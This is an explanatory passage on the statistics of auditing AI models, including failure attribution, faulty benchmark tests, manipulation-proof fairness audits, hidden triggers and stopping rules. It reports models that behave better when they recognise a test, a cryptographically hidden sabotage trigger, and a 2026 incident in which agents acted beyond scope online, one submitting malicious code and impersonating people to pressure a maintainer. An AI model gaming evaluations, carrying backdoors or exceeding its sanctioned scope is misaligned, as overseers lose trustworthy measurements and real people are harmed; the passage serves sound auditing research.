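*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a language model looked for the error in a failed task and blamed the wrong step. The agents had to find the volume of a fish bag in a University of Leicester paper about a dragon's diet. At step 3, one agent ran a web search with a poor description and got the wrong results. The agents searched again at step 21, also without success. The search at step 3 looked harmless, and the model instead blamed a file-reading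 step between the two searches, where the words "Error" and "file not found" appeared.

The paper's own method reruns the failed task several times and compares the transcripts. It treats actions that recur in failed runs but not in successful ones as suspicious. This found the responsible action in 54 of the 184 Who&When failures (29.35%), but each failure requires several extra runs.

Newer models do better when asked directly. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models named the right step in 43% to 52% of the 63 short transcripts and 25% to 39% of the 28 long ones. On the long transcripts, the best model got only four more right than the worst.

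Zheng and colleagues also found that models may contain more information about the error than appears in their answers. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of seven small open models. On the short transcripts, the classifiers identified the right step 37% to 48% of the time, compared with 11% to 24% for the best prompts. Training the classifiers requires labelled transcripts and access to the model's internals, which many auditors lack.

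Even a judge that is right half the time can help an auditor choose which step a person should read first. To confirm the judge's answer, the auditor can correct that step and let the agent continue. If the agent often solves the task without the correction, one success is weak evidence, so this check also needs several runs.

An auditor who can restart the agent from any point in the transcript can use restarts as the check in a bisection. Suppose the agent solves the task in 60% of restarts from a sound state and never recovers from a decisive error. Any success from the midpoint shows that the decisive error came later. Six failures in a row have only a 0.4% chance of happening from a sound state, so they point to an earlier error. Five halvings take at most 30 restarts and find the right step at least 98% of the time. In practice agents sometimes recover, so the problem becomes Karp and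 Kleinberg's, in which the success rate changes gradually. Some states also can't be restored, for example when the agent has sent an email or a website has changed.

### Tests that are wrong every time

Suppose a model really fails ten of the 1,024 items, and another 51 have faulty tests that reject every correct answer. A full run reports 61 failures. Running the list seven times and taking the majority result for each item still gives 61. Someone has to examine all 61 failures to find the 51 false ones, which would take about 30 hours at half an hour each.

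OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified for such faults in February 2026. It examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, out of 500 in the benchmark. At least 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that repaired every program correctly could score as low as 84%.

The audit reveals a risk in looking for failures mainly among hard items. Nearly every model fails an item with a faulty test, so the item looks hard. Some of the failures that Asgari and colleagues found among the SWE-bench Verified tasks judged hardest may therefore be due to faulty tests rather than the agent.

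Tests can also be wrong in the model's favour. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench Verified problems during training, so a pass may reflect memory rather than skill. A wrong pass is harder to find than a wrong failure, because there are usually many more passes to examine. If ten of the 963 passes in the example above are wrong, the auditor has to examine about 249 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

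When bisecting ranked items, an auditor can check seven different items of nearly the same difficulty instead of checking one item seven times. This takes no more checks and protects against a single faulty test. If 10% of the items have faulty tests, scattered at random, and the model's true result is the same on all seven, the majority result is right 99.7% of the time. Near the boundary between passes and failures, the seven true results may differ, and the auditor can then locate the boundary only roughly.

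## Models that change, or behave differently, when audited

If ten of 1,024 items fail, 264 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. That count applies to the model the auditor checked, on the inputs the auditor sent. The auditor can conclude little from it if the provider later replaces or updates the model, if users send different inputs, or if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

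### A new model with the same answers

Suppose a lender passes an audit and then replaces its model. The auditor can resend its old queries, so the lender chooses a replacement that gives the same answers to all of them. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) worked out how many queries an auditor needs for the audit's conclusion to hold for any such replacement.

The audit estimates demographic parity, the difference between two groups in the share of favourable decisions. The auditor knows what kind of model the lender uses, such as a linear classifier, and the replacement must be of the same kind. An audit is manipulation-proof with tolerance ε if every model of that kind consistent with the audited answers has a parity value within ε of the auditor's estimate.

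One of their examples fits the list of 1,024 items. Suppose the items are applicants from one group, the model may approve any combination of them, and it rejects everyone in the other group. The parity value is then the share of the 1,024 that the model approves. Estimating this share to within 25 percentage points, with 90% probability, takes at most 24 random checks, and a longer list would not need more. A manipulation-proof estimate with the same tolerance takes 512 checks. After 511, the lender could still approve or reject all 513 remaining applicants. The shares in those two cases differ by more than 50 points, so no estimate can be within 25 points of both.

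Searches for failures have the same weakness. After the model passes 264 checks, the lender could replace it with one that fails all the other 760 items. To guarantee that no replacement fails more than ten items, the auditor must check at least 1,014 of the 1,024.

Known structure reduces the number of checks needed. Suppose a known ranking separates failures from passes, both in the audited model and in any replacement. The 11 checks that map the audited model then map every replacement too, because an adjacent pass and fail determine the results for the rest of the list. If the auditor only wants the failure rate to within five percentage points, four checks are enough, compared with 922 when the items have no structure. But the auditor has to trust that the ranking will hold for a model that may not exist yet.

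### The lower bound for manipulation-proof audits

Yan and Zhang calculate the minimum number of checks with an adversary argument. Let V be the set of models that agree with all the answers so far. Its cost is the number of further checks the auditor needs:

- If the parity values in V span at most 2ε, the cost is 0, because the midpoint is within ε of all of them.
- Otherwise, the cost is 1 plus the cost of the models that remain after the best next query and the least helpful answer to it.

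A plan that always sends the best next query needs at most the worst-case number of checks calculated for the full set of possible models. No plan without randomness can guarantee an accurate estimate with fewer. If such a plan stops earlier, the opponent can leave two models that agree with every answer but have parity values that differ by more than 2ε. The plan reports the same estimate for both, so it is wrong by more than ε for at least one.

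Random sampling needs fewer checks than this bound if the auditor only wants an estimate for the current model, but in the example above it cannot make the audit manipulation-proof with fewer.

The best plan is usually impractical, because even closely approximating the number of checks it needs is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. Yan and Zhang give a second method, which guesses a model and looks for a small set of checks that would determine the parity value if the guess were right. If the results match the guess, the audit ends. Otherwise, the method uses them to make a better guess. It can take more checks than the best plan, by a factor that depends on how many wrong guesses it makes and on the logarithms of the numbers of possible models and inputs.

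### When choosing queries carefully does not help

These savings come from knowing what the replacement model can and cannot do. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved that when a model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, no choice of queries, adaptive or fixed, gives a stronger guarantee than a random sample with the same number of people from each group.

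The parity value can lie anywhere from −100 to +100 points, a range of 200. After the audit, the remaining range is the unchecked percentage of one group plus the unchecked percentage of the other. With 512 applicants in each group and 128 checks in each, it is 75 + 75 = 150 points, whichever applicants the auditor picked. The auditor's only useful choice is how to divide the checks between the groups. If one group has 224 members and the other 800, using 200 checks on the smaller group narrows the range by 89 points, while using them on the larger one narrows it by 25.

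The same result applies when the auditor does not know what kind of model the provider uses, because any pattern of answers is then possible.

Godinot and colleagues show how flexibility matters with a toy model that stores answers for a limited number of people and rejects everyone else. Suppose one group has 300 people and the other has 700. If the model can store 50 answers, it can approve at most 50 people, so its possible parity values span only 24 points before the first check. If it can store 700, they span the full 200 points.

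The researchers also tested four kinds of model on three datasets (exam results, criminal records and incomes) and audited 10% of each. The better a kind of model could fit random labels, the more freedom the provider had after the audit. On two of the datasets, the most flexible models left the provider nearly the full range. Linear models left little room on the larger datasets but more on the exam data, which covers only 395 students.

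Godinot and colleagues conclude that auditors cannot check the large models now in use more efficiently than by random sampling. Their proof is weaker for models that do not fit every possible pattern. For those models it gives only a minimum for the remaining range, and well-chosen queries might get closer to that minimum than random ones. The researchers did not test language models. Even so, an auditor has no short list of ways a language model might behave, and a developer can train one to keep a few hundred chosen answers while changing others.

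If a provider replaces the audited model with one chosen to match it on the old queries, the auditor needs new random items to detect the change. An auditor who checks the deployed model on 264 new items has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure if that model has ten. At $1.43 a check, each repeat costs about $380, and it works best if the provider cannot predict when it will happen.

### Many groups at once

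Real audits often compare more than two groups. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) audits the largest difference between any two of k groups. Eight groups, for example, form 28 pairs. The method learns how the model's decisions compare across groups without trying to reconstruct the whole model.

The number of queries depends partly on the inter-group star number. Roughly, this is the largest number of comparisons whose results could each change without changing the others. On the 32 by 32 grid, 63 results could each change this way. With tolerance ε, the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to the star number or 1/(2ε), whichever is smaller. When ε is 1%, 1/(2ε) is 50. A second measure of how varied the possible comparisons are sets another minimum.

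Ajarra and Basu also consider an owner who tracks the auditor's running estimate and falsifies some answers to hide a disparity. A robust version of the method still works if each answer has less than a 50% chance of being false, regardless of earlier answers, but it needs more queries. An owner who always lies about the same comparisons does not meet this condition.

### Updates after the audit

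Many changes are ordinary updates, and a rule that freezes every audited answer can block them. In an earlier paper, *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) object that the manipulation-proof approach can require so many fixed answers that the owner can hardly change the model. In their alternative, the owner tells the auditor which models it might switch to. The auditor receives a random sample of the current model's decisions and looks for candidates with the same parity value. A weak audit finds one such candidate, and a strong audit finds all of them.

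For a finite list of F candidates, they give a sufficient sample size for a weak audit of about

(18/ε²) × ln(8F/δ),

where ε is the tolerance and δ the chance of error. With 1,000 candidates, a tolerance of five points and a 5% chance of error, that is about 86,000 decisions. Estimating the parity of a single model with the same tolerance and confidence takes about 7,000 by a similar calculation. Auditing each new model as it arrives could therefore need fewer decisions unless the owner expects a dozen or more updates, although both formulas are cautious.

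For an infinite class of candidates, the number of decisions an audit needs grows at least in proportion to D/ε². D, which Ajarra and Basu call the statistical parity dimension, measures how many different parity values the candidates can produce on a small sample. For example, a linear classifier with two features can approve three people in eight different patterns. If two of them belong to one group and one to the other, these patterns produce only five different gaps in approval rate between the groups, so D is log2 5, or about 2.3. The corresponding measure for learning the classifier itself is 3. If that measure is infinite, no finite sample is enough for an audit.

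In the paper's experiments, the owner replaces a simple statistical model with a neural network or a random forest. According to the text, errors in the parity estimate stayed below half a percentage point, but the paper's summary of results with 1,000 decisions lists larger errors of 2.3 points on criminal records and 0.8 points on exam results.

An update can change which items fail without changing the parity value or the failure rate. For example, it can fix the ten items that failed and make ten others fail. Such an update can invalidate a located failure, an 11-check map and a full map of 1,024 items.

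The method also relies on the owner to announce its plans. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked GPT-4 the same questions about prime numbers in March and June 2023, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. Services that supposedly run the same model can also behave differently. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models with the versions Meta had published, and the outputs of 11 differed measurably.

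An auditor can look for changes in a model by rerunning earlier items. If an update reverses the result on 5% of items, 59 random reruns have a 95% chance of including at least one reversal. If it reverses 1%, the auditor needs 299 reruns for the same chance. An unchanged model's answers can also vary, so the auditor needs repeated results from before the update for comparison. Comparing the full text of the answers can reveal changes that don't alter any pass or fail result.

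Some laws specify when a system must be audited again. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) reports that New York City requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools before first use and every year after. The EU's AI Act calls for a new assessment whenever a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system. A yearly audit can miss many updates, and the EU rule depends on someone noticing and reporting substantial changes.

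### Inputs that are rare in testing and common in use

A model can fail more often in use than in testing even if it stays the same. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that developers test on a dataset with very little snow. A customer in a snowy region then drives through snow on nearly every trip.

Srivastava's bound for random test samples measures how wrong the auditor's estimate can be. Let ε be the share of trigger inputs in testing, δ their share in use, and L the extra harm they cause on a scale from 0 to 1. For any way of estimating the risk in use from m random test inputs, there is a model for which the expected error is at least

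(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

Suppose snow makes up 0.1% of test inputs and 50% of inputs in use, and the car always fails in snow and never otherwise.

| Random test inputs | Chance that none contains snow | Minimum expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 11.3 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 37% | 4.6 points |
| 2,995 | 5% | 0.6 points |

With 100 inputs, this minimum is about 500 times the minimum from Srivastava's adaptive bound, which applies to triggers that are as rare in use as in testing.

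As with the adaptive bound, the auditor cannot tell a safe model from a faulty one until a test input hits the trigger. Here the safe car fails 0% of the time in use and the faulty one 50%, so any single estimate for both is wrong by at least 25 percentage points on average. The published bound uses half that figure, so it is weaker than it could be.

An auditor can still work out how many test checks are needed to detect failures in use if they know how much the inputs may differ. If no kind of input is more than ten times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in testing. To have a 95% chance of detecting a 1% failure rate in use, the auditor must plan for a 0.1% rate in testing, which takes 2,995 checks instead of 299. Snow is 500 times as common in use as in testing, so the auditor would need about 150,000 checks.

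Drawing the test inputs from real use brings the number of checks needed back to 299. An auditor without access to real inputs can list the kinds that might become common and test each one separately. Running 299 checks on each of 20 kinds takes 5,980 checks, which would cost about $8,550 at $1.43 each. If the failure rate exceeds 1% under any mixture of these kinds, it must exceed 1% for at least one of them, and the audit has at least a 95% chance of finding a failure there. This method does not cover kinds of input that the auditor did not think of.

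Someone could also hide a trigger so well that no list of triggers would include it. Srivastava describes a model that misbehaves only when two parts of the input match under a secret mathematical function. A person with the key can produce matching inputs, but an auditor who has neither the key nor any way to compute the function can only guess. If each part has 128 bits, a billion random guesses have about a 3 in 10^30 chance of finding a match. The result assumes that functions of this kind are hard to reverse, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It applies to deliberate sabotage, not to failures with ordinary triggers such as snow.

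### Models that recognise tests

A model may be able to tell test prompts from real ones if they look different. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models a mix of test and real-world transcripts and asked which were tests. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline.

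Some models also say, without being asked, that they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model did so in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. Both results concern models from 2025, and newer models may recognise tests more or less often.

How far recognition distorts an audit depends on how often it turns a failure into a pass. Neither percentage measures this, because a model can say that it suspects a test and then behave as usual, or recognise a test without saying so. Suppose a model would fail 1% of prompts in ordinary use but behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and that it is equally likely to recognise a test on every prompt.

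| Share of tests recognised | Failure rate in the audit | Checks for a 95% chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 299 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 598 |
| 80% | 0.2% | 1,497 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 29,956 |
| All | 0% | no number is enough |

The effect is worse if the prompts the model would otherwise fail are the ones it recognises most easily as tests. For example, a crude test of dangerous behaviour may be easier to recognise than a routine question.

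Bisection can also go wrong if later versions of a model recognise the test and earlier ones do not. A fault can then seem to disappear during training even though the model has only learned to avoid it when tested.

An auditor can look for this effect by running the same tasks with and without signs of testing, such as the file path in AgentHarm that contained the word "benchmark". If the model fails 10% of tasks without the sign and 2% with it, about 140 checks of each version have an 80% chance of showing the difference at the 5% significance level. Finding no difference shows only that this sign had no effect, and the model may still respond to others that the auditor has not noticed.

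The auditor can make tests more realistic by basing them on real conversations, with users' private details removed. Checking a sample of the model's conversations after release is more realistic still, because those conversations are not tests. The auditor should also send some queries from ordinary accounts, since a provider could recognise the auditor's account and send its queries to a different model.

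### Query access and internal access

With query access, an auditor sends inputs to a model and sees its outputs. Internal (white-box) access also lets the auditor examine the numbers inside the model. Srivastava analyses an auditor who uses a probe, a program that reads these numbers and predicts whether an input has set off a hidden trigger.

The quality of a probe, γ, is the share of triggers it catches plus the share of other inputs it correctly clears, minus 1. A perfect probe has γ = 1, and a coin toss has γ = 0. To estimate the risk in use to within r, with a chance of error of at most η, Srivastava states that

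18/(γ²r²) × ln(12/η)

inputs from use are enough, along with the same number from testing. For an error of at most ten percentage points with 95% confidence, a perfect probe needs about 9,900 of each. A probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input needs about 15,400, and one that is right 60% of the time needs about 247,000.

These figures do not strongly support internal access. An auditor who already has inputs from the model's use, and can judge its outputs on them, can average the harm without a probe, using 185 inputs for the same margin and confidence. A probe is more useful when judging outputs is expensive or when harm appears only much later.

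The correction for the probe's mistakes also fails in general. Suppose 10% of inputs set off the trigger, exactly those inputs cause harm, and the probe is right 90% of the time, both on inputs that set off the trigger and on inputs that don't. The true risk is 10%, but the method's estimate approaches about 1.2% as the auditor collects more samples. The stated sample size is therefore reliable only in special cases, such as when the probe is perfect.

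The auditor must also estimate the share of triggering inputs that the probe catches. An estimate accurate to within five percentage points requires about 380 examples of such inputs, and an auditor who has never seen the trigger won't have any.

Internal access helps more with models that recognise tests, because auditors can write their own examples of test-like and ordinary prompts. When Anthropic suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more often in some settings. Repeating the original queries could not have shown this, however many times auditors ran them.

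Cen and Alur argue that query access is the minimum for a meaningful audit because it provides evidence that clearly comes from the system, works the same way when the developer changes how the model is built, and does not expose trade secrets. They accept that it is not always enough, since queries cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. In those cases they suggest adding limited information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers, and say that access to the whole development process is often unnecessary. Godinot and colleagues put more weight on the limits of queries and hope their results will persuade regulators to demand further access.

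The two positions concern different claims, so they conflict less than they seem to. An auditor needs only query access to estimate how often a particular model fails on a particular set of inputs. An auditor who can inspect the deployed system can compare its weights, the numbers that define the model, with a copy from the audit to show that the provider has not replaced the model. Even an auditor with full internal access still needs a sample of real inputs, because an auditor cannot tell from the weights what users will ask.

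## When to stop, and what an audit may then claim

Suppose an auditor checks 264 items from the list of 1,024 and none fails. The auditor can then report an upper limit on the number of failing items, but only if they chose the items at random and did not stop just because the results looked good. The auditor cannot report that the model has no failures, because 760 items remain unchecked.

### An upper limit from a clean result

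If a model's failure rate is ε, m independent checks all pass with probability (1 − ε)^m. A high rate makes a clean result unlikely, so the auditor can rule out every rate at which m passes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is

1 − 0.05^(1/m),

which is slightly below 3/m. After 300 clean checks the exact limit is 0.99%, and 3/m gives 1%. The approximation is worse for small audits. After 11 clean checks the exact limit is 23.8%, and 3/m gives 27.3%.

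Statisticians call this a 95% upper confidence limit. The 95% describes the method, which has at most a 5% chance of giving a limit below the true rate, whatever that rate is. It does not mean that this particular model's rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit. That claim also needs a starting belief about the rate. If the auditor first treats all rates as equally likely, as in Thompson sampling, the limit after 122 clean checks is 2.41% instead of 2.43%. An auditor with good reason to suspect a fault would get a higher figure.

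For a random sample from a fixed list, the limit is the largest number of failures r for which

C(N − r, m)/C(N, m) ≥ 0.05.

If 264 random checks of the 1,024 items find no failures, the auditor can claim with 95% confidence that at most nine items, or 0.88% of the list, fail. The checks would miss all the failures just under 5% of the time if there were ten, and about 7% of the time if there were nine. Claiming with the same confidence that no item fails would take 973 clean checks.

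If the auditor finds failures, the 3 in 3/m becomes about 4.7 for one failure, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. One failure in 300 checks raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. The developer cannot bring it back to 1% by repairing that item, because the repaired model is a new version and needs a new random sample.

### What the limit does not cover

The limit applies to one version of the model, on inputs drawn the same way as the sample. It also applies only to failures the judge can detect. If the judge catches 80% of failures, the auditor must divide the limit by 0.8, so 299 clean checks support a limit of 1.25% instead of 1%.

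Related items are easier to overlook. Suppose 300 prompts consist of 30 templates, each with ten different names filled in. If the name never affects the result, the auditor has run only 30 independent checks, and the limit is 9.5%. In less extreme cases, survey statisticians divide the number of checks by

1 + (k − 1)ρ,

where k is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With k = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the 300 checks are worth about 81 and the limit is 3.6%. A clean audit gives no way to estimate ρ, because every result is the same. The auditor has to take it from earlier audits in which some items failed, or use one prompt from each template.

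### Ten failures in 122 runs

A July 2026 evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how much these details matter. AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the 122 runs took unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a change containing malicious code to a public software project, then posed as several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

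AISI counted 19 such actions, but the failure rate has to be based on the 10 runs that contained them, since one run can contain several. The rate is 10 out of 122, or 8.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 4.0% to 14.6%. This interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, while an upper limit puts the whole 5% on one side. If all 122 runs had been clean, the upper limit would have been 2.4%. Even that would have been weak evidence against a failure rate of one in 50, because a model with that rate would complete 122 runs without failing about 8.5% of the time.

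The overall rate also averages over large differences between models. Both actions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run, so the other nine runs were by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 10.0% to 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 14.9% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
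| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |

The overall failure rate of 8.2% depends on how many runs each model received. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5, we would expect about 26 failures at its rate, instead of 10. The clean results for the other five models are weak evidence about any one of them, because they averaged about nine runs each, and nine clean runs support an upper limit on the failure rate no lower than 28%.

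These intervals treat the runs as independent, but they were not. AISI reports that the 19 actions came mainly from a single sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. That agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them, so a failure in one run made failures in later runs more likely. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. If this dependence made the 122 runs equivalent to only 61 independent ones, the interval would widen to between 2.7% and 18.1%.

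The way the evaluation ended also matters, because any run still under way lost time in which it might have failed. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and AISI terminated all runs within an hour of the alert. The lost time could have been long. A software developer's blog post on the incident (Willison, 2026) reproduces a timeline of the most serious case, which spans 34.5 hours.

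The rate was also measured under unusual conditions. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Willison was not at all surprised that agents attacked real targets in that setting, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

### Stopping when the results look good

An auditor who stops at the first failure can calculate the upper limit on the failure rate at any point before then. A model with a 1% failure rate has less than a 5% chance of passing its first 299 checks, however often the auditor looks at the results. The limit becomes unreliable if the auditor continues after a failure and stops once the total looks acceptable.

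To test whether a model's failure rate is below 10%, an auditor could plan 29 checks and allow no failures, plan 46 and allow one, or use a larger plan from the table. Each plan, used alone, has at most a 5% chance of passing a model whose true failure rate is 10%. That limit doesn't apply if the auditor starts with 29 checks and moves on to the next plan whenever the model has too many failures to pass.

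| Total checks | Failures allowed | Chance that a model with a 10% rate has passed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% |
| 46 | 1 | 7.2% |
| 61 | 2 | 9.0% |
| 76 | 3 | 10.3% |
| 89 | 4 | 11.5% |

With five chances to stop, the risk of a wrong pass has more than doubled. If the auditor could continue forever, the model would be certain to pass eventually. Starting over also raises this risk. If a developer repeats a 299-check audit until one finds no failures, a model with a 1% failure rate has about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

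The statistician Abraham Wald devised a test in the 1940s that lets an inspector look at the results after every check. It can be understood as a series of bets. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the model's failure rate is 2%, against the claim that it is 10%. Each pass multiplies the wealth by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.089, and each failure multiplies it by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2.

If the true rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.089 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, so the auditor doesn't gain on average. If the rate is higher, the auditor loses on average. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) gives Ville's inequality, which states that when bets bring no average gain, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An auditor who stops when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of wrongly passing the model, however often they check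 the results.

An audit with no failures now takes 36 checks instead of 29, and each failure requires about 19 more passes. Wald's test also rejects the model if the wealth falls to 1/20. For a model with a 2% failure rate, the test ends after a little over 50 checks on average. The smallest fixed plan that keeps both kinds of error at or below 5% takes 89 checks.

Chugg and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, imagine a gambler who doubts that a system is fair and bets on the audit's results as they come in. For example, the auditor could compare pairs of applicants from two groups and record Z = 1 if only the first gets a loan, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. The gambler stakes a fraction λ of their wealth on each pair, which multiplies that wealth by 1 + λZ. If the groups have equal approval rates, Z averages zero and the gambler gains nothing on average.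 The auditor can change λ before each pair, using only earlier results.

With this method, the average number of observations needed to expose a gap Δ grows at most in proportion to

(1/Δ²) × ln(1/(αΔ²)).

At α = 5%, halving the gap from 20 percentage points to 10 makes this expression about five times as large. A model with a large disparity therefore fails the audit quickly, and the auditor does not have to guess the disparity beforehand.

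Betting can also produce a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that the auditor recalculates after every check. With at least 95% probability, all of the intervals contain the true rate, so the auditor may stop at any of them. To build one, the auditor runs a separate bet against each possible failure rate and keeps the rates whose bets have never reached 20 times the starting stake. The intervals are wider than ordinary confidence intervals. If the auditor spreads the money in each bet evenly over all lower rates, 122 clean checks give an upper limit of 3.6%, compared with 2.4% for an ordinary interval.

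### Failure rates from directed searches

A directed search chooses items because they are likely to fail, so the share of its checks that fail is not the model's failure rate. Suppose 2% of users' prompts concern legal documents, but an auditor who suspects a weakness there makes them half of a 200-check audit. Ten of the 100 legal prompts fail, and none of the other 100 do. The audit finds failures in 5% of its checks, but legal prompts are half of the audit and only 2% of what users send.

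The auditor can correct for this with importance sampling, which weights each failure by p/q, where p is the item's probability in ordinary use and q is its probability in the audit. Here the weight is 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 for a legal prompt and 0.98/0.5 = 1.96 for any other. The estimated failure rate is (10 × 0.04)/200, or 0.2%.

The estimate can be fragile. If a single ordinary prompt had also failed, its weight of 1.96 would have raised the estimate from 0.2% to about 1.2%. Even with no failures in 100 ordinary prompts, the failure rate among all ordinary prompts could still be as high as about 3%. The directed search measured the suspected weakness well but provides little information about failures elsewhere.

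Reweighting also requires the auditor to know p and q, and q must be above zero for every item that could fail. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that any method of searching for failures can yield a rate if the auditor can compute the ratio p/q for the items it selects. Thompson sampling chooses at random, so an auditor can calculate and record the probability of each choice. An upper confidence bound rule gives most items a probability of zero. When a language model writes new tests, the auditor usually knows neither how likely the model was to write a given prompt nor how likely a user is to send it. The simplest remedy is to estimate the rate from a separate random sample.

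When failures are rare, a random sample of that kind needs many checks. Seeing at least one failure with 95% probability takes about 3/ε checks, where ε is the failure rate, but estimating the rate to within a tenth of its value takes about 384/ε. For a rate of 0.1%, that is about 3,000 checks against 384,000. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) finds the same orders-of-magnitude difference when measuring how often a model reproduces its training text almost word for word.

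Importance sampling can make such estimates practical when the auditor controls the source of the randomness. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies it to the varying answers a model gives to the same prompt. The method steers a copy of the model towards harmful answers, so that they appear more often, then reweights each answer by how likely the original model was to give it.

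### How many kinds of failure remain unfound

An auditor who is collecting different kinds of failure needs another sort of stopping rule. The Good–Turing estimator gives the chance that the next check reveals a new kind. If f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in n checks, the estimate is

f₁/n.

We can see why by removing one of the n checks at random and treating it as the next one. It would reveal a new kind only if no other check found that kind, which is true of f₁ of the n checks.

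Suppose 1,000 random checks reveal 12 kinds of failure, four of them only once. The next check then has about a 0.4% chance of revealing a thirteenth kind, so finding one should take about 250 checks. At $1.43 each, that would cost about $358, and the auditor can decide whether a new kind of failure is worth that much. The estimate is rough because it is based on only four kinds seen once, and that number could easily have been two or seven by chance.

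Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German Enigma codes, and ecologists later used it to estimate how many species they had not yet seen. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applied it to fuzzing by treating each kind of program behaviour as a species. The paper cites a proof that the estimator's mean squared error is below 1/n, so the typical error for 1,000 checks is below 3.2 percentage points. That bound is too loose to be useful when the estimate is 0.4%, but the error is usually much smaller than the bound when new kinds are rare.

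The species can be things other than failures. A tester can count the branches of a program that each input reaches, or an auditor can sort transcripts by the tools an agent used. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that if no error has appeared, the estimated chance of a new species gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error. An error would itself be a new species, so it cannot be more likely than a new species of any kind.

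The Good–Turing bound can be weaker than the ordinary limit. If 10,000 transcripts contain no violation and 30 kinds of behaviour seen only once, Good–Turing gives 0.3%, while 3/m gives 0.03%. It can also be too low, because it gives zero when every observed kind of behaviour has appeared at least twice, even though an unseen kind may still exist. It therefore works better as a guide to when to stop searching than as a safety claim. It also assumes that every input comes from the same source, but a fuzzer that learns from its results keeps changing that source.

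### Forecasting failures that the audit was too small to see

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a failure that affects one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably miss it, but it would occur about a hundred times in ten billion prompts after deployment. To estimate such rates, researchers replace pass or fail with a graded score that shows how close the model came to failing on each prompt.

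Wu and Hilton tested four ways of doing this on small language models with one, two or four layers. As a harmless stand-in for a failure, they used the model ranking a chosen token first after a random input, such as a string of English words. For each model and each of eight kinds of input, they picked 256 tokens whose true probability of ranking first was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true probabilities by running 2^32 inputs (about 4.3 billion), but each method could use only 2^16 (65,536).

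Two methods used importance sampling. One raised the probability of input tokens that favoured the target, treating each position separately. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk towards inputs that favoured the target. The remaining two extrapolated from the model's internal numbers without searching for a failing input. The better one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), split each internal state into two parts and combined parts from different inputs, so that n inputs gave n² artificial states. The other fitted a bell curve to the numbers.

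Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, and the bell curve was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. But importance sampling works only if the search can find a failing input. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody could find an input that produces a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating hashes as random.

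Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, ran these methods on the same benchmark. Importance sampling often found no failing input for the rarest tokens and estimated a probability of zero. QLD avoided zeros but tended to estimate too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton's original scoring had partly hidden these problems because they corrected each method's estimates before scoring them. Fitting that correction required the true probabilities, which an auditor does not have.

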